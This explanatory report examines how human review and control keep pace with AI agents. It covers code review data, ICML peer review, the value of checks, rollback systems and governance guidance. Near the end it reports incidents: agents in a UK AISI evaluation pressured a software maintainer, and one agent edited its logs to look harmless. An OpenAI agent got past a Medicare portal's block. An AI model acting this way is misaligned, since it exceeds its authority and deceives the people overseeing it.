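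The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. In the queue above, this is like going from 40 requests a day to 80.

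| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the decline was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern from people who have run out of time, although approving without comment doesn't prove that someone failed to read the code.

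Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the verification gap. People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge or closure than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjustment for size. Measured from the first commit, they took 22% longer. They may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

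Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take more than about 66 hours in 2025, and this threshold then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, the same threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. The overall delay shrank because more code skipped the queue for these reviews. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some pull requests automatically.

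This company had many new code repositories and no limits on AI spending, so other firms may see smaller gains in output. Whether they also lose less human review depends on how they respond to the extra work.

### What a steady revert rate means

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. If unreviewed code were much worse, one would expect reverts to make up a larger share of pull requests. At this company, that share fell slightly, because reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use while pull requests as a whole rose 1.8-fold.

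He and colleagues also looked for repairs soon after a merge. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-authored pull request than after another one, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, because they were busier overall. Bug fixes per developer still grew 2.6-fold, faster than the total, but the data can't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones.

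These figures are good evidence that quality didn't collapse. They are weaker evidence that the missing reviews didn't matter. Suppose the company reverts 1% of reviewed changes and 1.5% of unreviewed ones. With 11% of changes unreviewed, the overall rate is 1.06%. With 32% unreviewed, it is 1.16%. Skipping review would make a change half as likely again to fail, and the revert rate would move by a tenth of a percentage point, which could easily disappear among other changes over two years. (These rates are invented.)

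A revert also requires someone to notice the fault. When fewer people read the code, some faults will stay in place longer, which makes the revert rate look better. The refund shop would have the same problem if it judged its agent by the number of complaints, because that count leaves out the ten customers who never noticed. Security holes and code that is hard to change can take years to cause trouble, and He and colleagues accept that their measures miss both. The company's chosen metric, merged pull requests, measured the extra output but not the change in who was checking it.

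### What reviewers say

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Almost half (47%) said they now more often gave code a less thorough review than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often.

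Descriptions of changes have improved: 47% of respondents said that missing context had become less common, while 20% said it had become more common. Yet 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. An agent can write a good description of a change even when the nominal author has never read the code.

About 78% of respondents thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The difficulty may well have come before the AI use, as it did for one interviewee, who built a review agent because reviews could otherwise have filled his whole day. The response rate was 9%, and people with strong feelings about code review may have been more likely to respond.

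### Public projects and AI research code

Evidence from public projects is easy to misread. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review for 61%, comments only from AI reviewers for 23%, and some sign of human involvement for 16%.

The 61% reflects which projects use agents, and how those projects record reviews, more than it reflects reviewers neglecting agents' code in particular. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody left a comment, so an approval without a comment counted as no review. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, compared with 65% of the people's. A person took part in about 30% of each.

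About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of comments on people's pull requests. So some of what looks like human review is a person operating the agent.

The trend may even be towards more review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% in early 2026. But for 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. The refund shop's rule that nobody approves her own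 payment suggests treating her as the author, though a developer who reads an agent's code closely is doing more than someone who rereads her own.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers open-source AI research code from 224 organisations. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Among pull requests without detectable AI use, the share formally reviewed by someone other than the author stayed near 80%. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but this difference disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally.

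Human comments per thousand lines fell much further, to 36% of their early 2024 rate where there was evidence of AI use and to 46% elsewhere. Reviewers may be paying as much attention in total as before, spread over far more code, although Bodkin and colleagues read the fall as a sign of declining attention. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would fall to about 35%. The median reviewer also still commented on three pull requests a month.

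Human review coverage was lowest for 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. At the lowest point, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, or about 40% in a fixed set of active repositories, compared with about half in early 2024.

### Peer review at ICML 2026

Scientific conferences face the same imbalance. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies on researchers to review each other's papers without pay. Its integrity chairs, Su and Su, wrote in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions to AI conferences had grown exponentially while the pool of good reviewers had grown much more slowly. The programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, wrote in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that generative AI was making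 the volume problem worse, and criticised authors who submit many small variations on one theme.

The encyclopedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning* lists 24,371 submissions for 2026, double the previous year's 12,107. One volunteer who oversees reviews described the result in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*. He had 16 papers to handle, far more than at any earlier conference, and had to fit the work into his working days and weekends.

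Unlike the software company, ICML makes reviewing a condition of submitting. Under its peer review FAQ, anyone who is an author on four or more papers has to review unless they get an exemption, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. The rule can't ensure that those reviewers are experienced or willing.

Some reviewers turned to language models, which were also adding to the number of papers to review. ICML had one set of rules that banned language models from reviewing altogether and another that allowed them for limited purposes, such as understanding a paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers attached to those papers had broken the rules on language models. The paper doesn't give overwork as the reason, and some reviewers would probably have broken the rules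 even with only two papers to read. But the case shows that assigning more reviews doesn't guarantee that a person will do the checking.

### Where future checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues model experience as a stock that people build up by doing routine work. If agents take over that work, firms lose the way junior staff become experts (the "Missing Junior Loop"), so fewer experts remain to check the agents. Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior staff turn their knowledge into training data and so help to replace themselves.

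At the refund shop, a member of staff learned by handling refunds herself that, after Christmas, ten days without a scan means only a backlog. If an agent handles all refunds from now on, her successor may know the rule but not when to distrust it. In the model's equation, halving a checker's experience doubles the time a check takes, so staff who could decide 50 requests a day would then manage 25.

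The evidence so far concerns learning more than jobs. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of reviewers said their exchanges with authors now felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code. One interviewee described himself as a messenger because his comments went straight back into the author's AI tool. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without saving much time on average.

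None of this shows that firms will run out of competent checkers. A shortage would take years to appear, and people may learn in other ways. Catalini and colleagues themselves suggest simulated practice, in which juniors work through cases purely to learn, as pilots do. Juniors might also learn from reviewing agents' work, particularly if it makes them think about design earlier. In the same survey, 71% of reviewers said their attention had shifted to higher-level questions such as design and intent. But it is unclear whether people who have never written much code can answer those questions well.

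A firm has little reason to pay for this training, since a junior it trains may leave and take the expertise to a competitor. Juniors used to cover much of the cost by doing useful routine work while they learned. So the loss seems likely to continue unless firms treat training as a separate expense.

### Should people stop reviewing every change?

One response to human reviewers falling behind is to remove them. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can serve every stated goal of code review more cheaply and quickly, and that having agents write while people must review everything is a dead end. In a shorter essay, Monperrus says that review works only when the author and the reviewer work at similar speeds. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he applies it to research papers as well as code.

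Some companies already work without human code review. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software firm, instructs its agents that people must not review code. By contrast, OWASP, a security organisation, and Debian, a project that maintains an operating system, require a person to review every change.

The case against compulsory review is strong. At the company that doubled its output, people had approved about half of all pull requests without comment even before the surge. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Requiring a signature on every change would add approvals and let managers believe that someone had understood the code, even if no one had. Bodkin and colleagues, who want more human oversight, agree that approval without comprehension is meaningless.

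The claim that agents can serve every goal of review is much weaker. AI reviewers are fast, but the best one in the Django test still accepted 45% of the wrong changes. They also can't give the rest of the team an understanding of their own software. Developers in the survey disagreed about whether review still did this well, but some interviewees hesitated to automate review because it was their main way of following what was happening in the product.

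Monperrus also writes that the only stable arrangement is for AI to both write and review the code, but this doesn't follow from the difference in speed. An organisation can slow its agents down, though it would lose some useful output. It can also use tests and database lookups to settle most questions and leave the rest to people. If it relies on AI reviewers, it still needs people who can tell when those reviewers are wrong, which becomes harder once nobody has read the code for a few years.

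A company could test much of this on its own code by sending a random half of its lower-risk changes to an AI reviewer alone and the other half to an AI reviewer and a person, then counting the faults found in each half over the following year. It would have to search both halves with equal care, because otherwise the half people looked at less could appear to have fewer faults than it does.

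## Deciding which outputs to check, and how closely

The refund shop's reviewers can decide 50 cases a day, and its agents can produce far more. If the reviewers take cases in the order they arrive, they may spend the morning on 20-euro refunds while a wrong 600-euro refund goes out unchecked.

### What a check is worth

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output goes through, and c the chance that a check catches the error in time. Without a check, the shop expects to lose pL. With one, it expects to lose p(1 − c)L. The difference is pcL, so a check that costs k is worth making when

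p × c × L > k

Suppose 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, a check catches 80% of the wrong ones, and the shop loses the full amount of any it misses. Checking a 240-euro refund then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 240 = 3.84 euros on average, and checking a 20-euro refund saves 0.32 euros. If a manual check costs three euros, the break-even refund is 187.50 euros, so the shop should check the larger refund and pay the smaller one unchecked.

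The value of a check depends as much on the catch rate as on the error rate. If staff caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds (the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands), checking the 240-euro refund would be worth 65 cents. An automatic database lookup costs so little that it is worth running even for a 20-euro refund.

When reviewers have no spare time, each check takes time from another, so it helps to compare checks by value per minute. Checking a 600-euro refund is worth 9.60 euros, but if it takes 15 minutes, that is 0.64 euros a minute. A three-minute check of a 240-euro refund is worth 1.28 euros a minute, so it should come first if some refunds have to go unchecked. The shop should also count customers' losses when it values a check, or it will skip checks that mainly protect customers.

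*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) gives software teams an informal version of this rule, advising them to match review effort to how much harm a mistake would do. A configuration change gets an automatic style check and a glance. A change to payment code gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security review and a person who owns that system. This advice is a practitioner's judgement, and Osmani doesn't compare teams that work this way with teams that don't.

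### When the averages mislead

The rule depends on an error rate that the shop may not know. At an error rate of 0.5%, checking the 240-euro refund is worth 0.96 euros, and at 5% it is worth 9.60 euros. A shop that never checks refunds below 187.50 euros also won't notice if more of them start to go wrong, so it has to check some of them at random, even though the formula says each of these checks is worth less than it costs.

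The formula gives the wrong value for a check when errors occur together. Suppose that on one day in 50, a carrier changes its tracking page and the agent reads every parcel as lost. All 200 of that day's 20-euro refunds are wrong, and other days have no errors. The average error rate is still 2%, so the formula values each check at 32 cents. But if a reviewer checks one refund before any payments go out, and stops the batch when she finds an error, she could save 4,000 euros on a bad day. The first check each morning is therefore worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 4,000 = 64 euros, and later checks that morning are worth much less.

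The rule is least useful for catastrophic losses. Suppose an agent could delete the shop's only order database, at a cost of two million euros. A check that catches 80% of errors would be worth 1.60 euros if the chance of deletion is one in a million, and 160 euros if it is one in 10,000. The shop has no data to show which probability is closer to the truth. Because the rule uses an average, it also counts one loss that closes the shop the same as many small losses with the same total, although the shop can survive the small ones. For actions that could cause catastrophic losses, a fixed control or removing the agent's access is better.

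### Tiers of control

Most organisations can't estimate an error rate for every kind of action, so they sort actions into a few tiers. The UT Austin slides use five, based on consequence and reversibility. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) also classifies actions by reversibility and impact. Huang and Zhou warn that too few categories will block safe actions, while too many are hard to maintain.

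*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. An action's reach is the number of people and systems it affects. Huang and Zhou suggest limiting reach with nested restrictions such as an isolated workspace, network limits and budget caps, partly because actions that are safe individually can do damage together. For example, if the shop caps the agent's refunds at 5,000 euros a day, it can't lose more than that a day to wrong refunds.

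It also makes sense to move an action up a tier when untrusted text supplied something consequential, such as the recipient's account for a refund. Planted instructions contributed to only 21 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, compared with 130 for actions that didn't match what the user wanted, but an attacker can choose the most damaging error and repeat it. A criterion that covered any influence from untrusted text would be too broad, because every refund starts with a customer's message.

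The table adapts the UT Austin tiers to the shop.

| Control | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs automatically | The action changes nothing | Reading the carrier's tracking page |
| Runs automatically and saves a snapshot | Only the agent's workspace changes, and the agent can restore it | Editing a test copy of the refund code |
| Runs and notifies staff | Colleagues see the change and can reverse it | Marking an order "under investigation" |
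| One person must approve | The effect reaches a customer or outside firm, or untrusted text supplied the recipient | Refunding 240 euros to the sister's account |
| Two people must approve | Nobody can undo the action, and it affects many people | Deleting old order records |

Read strictly, the fourth row would cover every refund, but the shop's gate allows some refunds of up to 250 euros without a manual check. By the formula, skipping the check on a 250-euro refund makes sense only if fewer than 1.5% of such refunds are wrong.

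The tier should depend on what an action does rather than the task that led to it. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, describes asking an agent to create a button, which sounds harmless. The agent was running in a mode that approves actions automatically. It clicked the new button, which was meant for an email agent, and connected to an old version without safeguards, and fifty colleagues received false emails.

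People can also overestimate how easily they can undo an action. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had recovered from the harm, the loss was permanent. People are probably more likely to report permanent losses, so the true share may be lower. Still, a file edit belongs in the second row only if a snapshot exists.

### What a clean sample shows

The lower tiers let many outputs through unchecked, but the shop can estimate how many are wrong by checking a random sample. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random outputs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the shop finds no errors in 300, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With no errors in n outputs, this upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

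This calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample of 300 puts the error rate below about 1.25%.

Finding no errors in a sample gives little protection against rare, severe ones. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 requests a year, and in one case in 10,000 it sends a stranger the customer list, which costs the shop 50,000 euros. The shop should expect two such cases a year, but a sample of 300 requests has only a 3% chance of containing one. The shop therefore needs a gate or individual approval for sending customer data, and can reserve sampling for actions whose worst outcome is a small loss.

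The sample also applies only to the agent that produced it. A new model version, a change to the agent's instructions or a redesigned tracking page can suddenly change the error rate. At five audits a day, collecting 300 takes 60 days, so a shop whose model changes every two months would finish sampling each version only around the time it was replaced. The shop can test a new version on old requests with known answers before release, then audit more outputs in the first few days.

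### Acting first and checking later

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that produces it. It proposes letting agents act first, with an undo function where possible and "damage confinement" where it isn't. For instance, a user might accept the risk that a pizza goes to the wrong address but keep the agent away from her bank.

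There are several ways to leave room for a later check:

- With a draft, the agent writes a message and a person sends it.
- With a staging copy, the agent changes a copy, and someone compares it with the original before replacing it.
- With delayed sending, messages or payments wait for a fixed time, during which staff can cancel them.
- A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none do.
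- A rollback restores an earlier saved state.

The shop could hold the agent's refunds until five o'clock. A reviewer reading the day's list might notice 40 refunds for the same carrier, a pattern she could easily miss if she reviewed them one at a time. But the delay protects the shop only if someone checks the list before five.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for review. It also shows the agent which files each command changed and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but they stayed staged, so a user could still reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, by asking the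 user first.

The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was unusually easy to spot. A program played the user, so the test doesn't show whether a real person would have rejected the three remaining changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with about the same success rate, but this count leaves out the user's final review.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to remote services. Its system takes snapshots of local files and running programs, and records how to reverse each supported change to a remote service. For example, it saves the old values in a database row before an agent changes them. A rollback can then restore both a local report and the remote database, so that they don't contradict each other. The system added only 1% to 3% to completion time in administration tasks.

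Being able to undo actions may also make agents more capable. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes STRATUS, a group of agents that repair cloud services and can return a service to a safe state when a repair fails. On two benchmarks, its repairs succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as those of earlier agents. Rollback may not explain the whole gain, because STRATUS also divides the work between specialised agents.

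Such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### When effects leave the system

Undoing an agent's actions works best when the organisation controls everything the agent has changed. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, explain that snapshots can restore an agent's local files, but an external change is reversible only if the system staged it first. Otherwise someone has to compensate for it with a new action, such as asking the sister to return the 240 euros. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) calls compensation weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions. For example, nobody can undo the disclosure of a password once an agent has read it.

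*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently according to whether it can reverse them. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole transaction succeeds. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

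The researchers tested this in 500 runs that ended in failure or cancellation, so no confirmation should have gone out.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails in a matching set of valid runs. Its record of sending no invalid emails is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.74%. This limit is slightly higher than the 3/n rule gives because the researchers used a two-sided interval. Two older methods also sent no invalid emails, but they needed more code for each tool. With faults in 30% of tool calls, Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly. Restoring a checkpoint completed 16, and the other methods in that test completed at most two.

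As the table shows, the protection depends on a developer classifying each action correctly. Atomix also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If it pays a refund and the confirmation email then fails, the money has already gone. It doesn't check whether an action is right either, so it would refund a parcel the agent had wrongly identified as lost, unless the shop attached its own check before the final step.

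A lost confirmation can also cause damage. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where an outside service carried out an action but the network dropped its reply. Agents that simply retried repeated the effect in 53% of trials. They charged twice for a subscription renewal in 60% of the renewal trials and duplicated a wire transfer in 35% of the transfer trials.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and run it only once. It eliminated duplicates in the three tasks where the service supported it. Across all 12 tasks, the duplicate rate fell only to 45%, because six of the other nine services had no protection against duplicates. The main tests used small open models, though commercial models showed a similar gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault. The shop should therefore confirm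 that its payment provider supports these keys, or have its code check the ledger before retrying a refund.

### Producing less, and making output easier to check

If reviewers still can't keep up, the shop can limit what its agents produce. If 5% of an agent's outputs need a person and staff can review 50 a day, the agent can produce at most 1,000 outputs a day, and somewhat fewer if the shop wants to avoid long waits. To double that without more reviewers, the shop has to halve the share that needs review. It could also stop agents from starting new cases that need review whenever 40 are waiting, while routine refunds continue.

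Osmani advises companies to measure their review capacity and choose deliberately how to use it. He also cites a study of 33,707 agent-written pull requests, in which a program used signals such as file type and size to predict which ones would take the most effort to review. Such predictions could help a team decide which pull requests to turn away or split up. But he gives no measurements of how limiting volume affects results. Human review declined at the company that doubled its output without a limit, but that case doesn't show whether a limit would have left the company better off.

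Smaller changes may also help reviewers. Osmani recommends having agents produce changes small enough for a person to read. But splitting a large change can be hard. When Boonstra's team at Google tried it, the first part depended on the second and the second on the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week the main version was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole. Each part therefore has to work on its own, which is easier to arrange before the agent starts writing. Neither Osmani nor Boonstra measured whether smaller changes led reviewers to catch more errors.

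Osmani would also refuse to review code that arrives without a statement of purpose, test output and proof that someone ran it. He advises reading changes to the tests before the code itself, because an agent may have rewritten a test to accept broken behaviour. Boonstra's team attaches an AI-written guide to every change, listing what was altered, what might break and how risky the change is. The guide can help a reviewer decide where to look, but its claims are themselves unchecked, and Boonstra reports no measured benefit from it.

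The evidence is better for attaching records that a reviewer can inspect. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved less than half as many unsafe requests when the screen showed the relevant facts. But decisions took about twice as long, so providing more evidence doesn't necessarily make checking quicker.

Showing reviewers the relevant records can save time when they would otherwise have to look everything up. The shop's code could put the tracking record, the ledger entry and the account holder's name next to each refund. If that cut the cost of a check from three euros to one without lowering the catch rate, the break-even refund would fall from 187.50 euros to 62.50.

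## Who is responsible inside organisations and in law

A shop that pays refunds below 187.50 euros without a manual check has accepted that some of them will be wrong. If a customer disputes one, someone has to explain who chose that limit, which agent made the payment, and how the shop knows what happened. This is much easier if the shop assigned responsibilities before the agent made its first payment.

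### What to settle before an agent starts

An organisation first needs a list of its agents. The list can go out of date quickly, because staff can start an agent from a laptop, agents can start subagents, and suppliers add agents to software the organisation already uses. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend regularly comparing the list with the agents that are actually running. Any agent missing from the list should get no access.

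The refund agent's entry might look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which agent is it? | Refund agent, with its own login |
| Whose authority does it act under? | The head of customer service, who may approve refunds of up to 1,000 euros |
| What may it do without asking? | Refund up to 250 euros on a lost order, to the account that paid |
| Who may approve other refunds? | Two named members of staff, up to 1,000 euros |
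| Who owns the result? | The head of customer service |
| Which records can the agent not change? | The gate's log and the payment provider's ledger |

The agent needs its own login so that records show who acted. If it logs in as Anna from customer service, the ledger will show that Anna paid the sister. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, also recommends recording whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular person. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

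Giving an agent a separate login doesn't prevent misuse. In one scenario from the six agencies, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent approved the payments. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, describes a payroll agent with narrow authority in a case study for IMDA. Before each monthly payroll run, the head of human resources issues the agent a digital credential that lists the employee records it may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those terms and logs the attempt. This is the company's own account, and it includes no error rates.

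Responsibility is easiest to assign if the organisation separates the jobs involved. At the accountancy firm PwC Singapore, one person owns the decision to use a report-writing system, a technical team builds and monitors it, and specialists check each draft. At the shop, the developers would answer for a gate that applies its rules wrongly, a member of staff for a refund she approved, and the head of customer service for the decision to leave small refunds unchecked. If nobody is responsible for that decision, the staff who handle complaints will probably get the blame for a policy they didn't choose.

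The agent also has to be unable to alter or delete the records. The six agencies describe an agent with permission to install software updates across a company. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, that a person review any request to delete one, and that independent monitoring compare agents' reports with system records.

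### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how organisations should identify agents and grant them authority. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie that action to a person's approval. The paper received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST then published ten principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them.

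The table compares these principles with the other two sets of guidance.

| Guidance | Approval | Identity | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, as Biometric Update summarises it | People become involved when the stakes rise | Each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it | A trail that the agent can't alter and that reveals tampering |
| IMDA | People approve high-stakes and irreversible actions, and the organisation audits how well they do it | Each agent has a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department | Agents' actions and every delegation of authority |
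| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, never the agent | Each agent has its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry | Full logs, kept where agents can't write to them |

None of this guidance is binding. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow the framework.

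The documents agree on most points but differ on which tasks agents should be given. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while IMDA's case studies include payroll and the screening of job applicants. A shop that followed the agencies' advice strictly might not let an agent pay refunds. The agencies also suggest that agents validate each other's outputs and that several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions. These checks offer less protection than they appear to, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

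The US government has also published guidance on handling agents that exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies issued on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's explicit or implicit limits. One practice is to start or resume a run only once the organisation's leaders are satisfied with a risk assessment.

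The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused with planted instructions, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. That may help researchers separate a model's own misbehaviour from an attack, but a shop needs a broader definition. If planted text leads the refund agent to pay a stranger, the shop loses the money whether or not the definition covers the payment, and it needs someone responsible for responding. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving organisations exposed when agents harm them. He co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest, but both incidents below affected outsiders.

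### Survey evidence

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many organisations have settled these questions. In a July 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees checked no more than a fifth of it. The question covered content, such as a chatbot's reply to a customer, so readers can infer little from the answers about who may approve an agent's actions.

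In a 2025 survey for SailPoint, which sells identity and access management software, 44% of companies said they had policies to secure their AI agents, and 52% said they could track and audit the data those agents used or shared. SailPoint benefits if companies feel unprepared. The phrase "policies to secure" agents is also broad, so a company with one general rule and no named owner for any agent could truthfully answer yes.

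Both surveys are also old for such a fast-changing practice, and both rely on respondents' accounts of their own employers. A better survey would ask a company for its list of agents and then check its network for agents missing from the list.

### The UK evaluation incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced AI models for the government, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. Staff had authorised open internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do without them.

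The agents hadn't been authorised to target real people or organisations, but they hadn't been told not to either. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody was monitoring the evaluation in a way that could have stopped this behaviour as it happened. It began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. For up to three days before that, the main safeguard was the caution of outsiders who did not know they were part of a test.

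The authorisation had also become outdated. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, checking that tasks can be solved as intended, and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour.

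This is AISI's fairly candid account of its own failure, and AISI planned to have METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. The incident also gives a practical reason to keep independent logs, because when someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It requested data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the portal blocked the request. The agent got around the restriction and opened files that weren't public.

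According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, officials described the agent's use of three other government websites as authorised access to public information. The agent was therefore allowed to look for public data but not to get past a refusal. Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from documents tabled in parliament.

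| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a security flaw |

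OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It therefore had a record of what the agent did, but took almost eight weeks to find and document the breach. It emailed the agency 29 days later, at an address for security tips from the public, and the email went unread for about 35 hours. The prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

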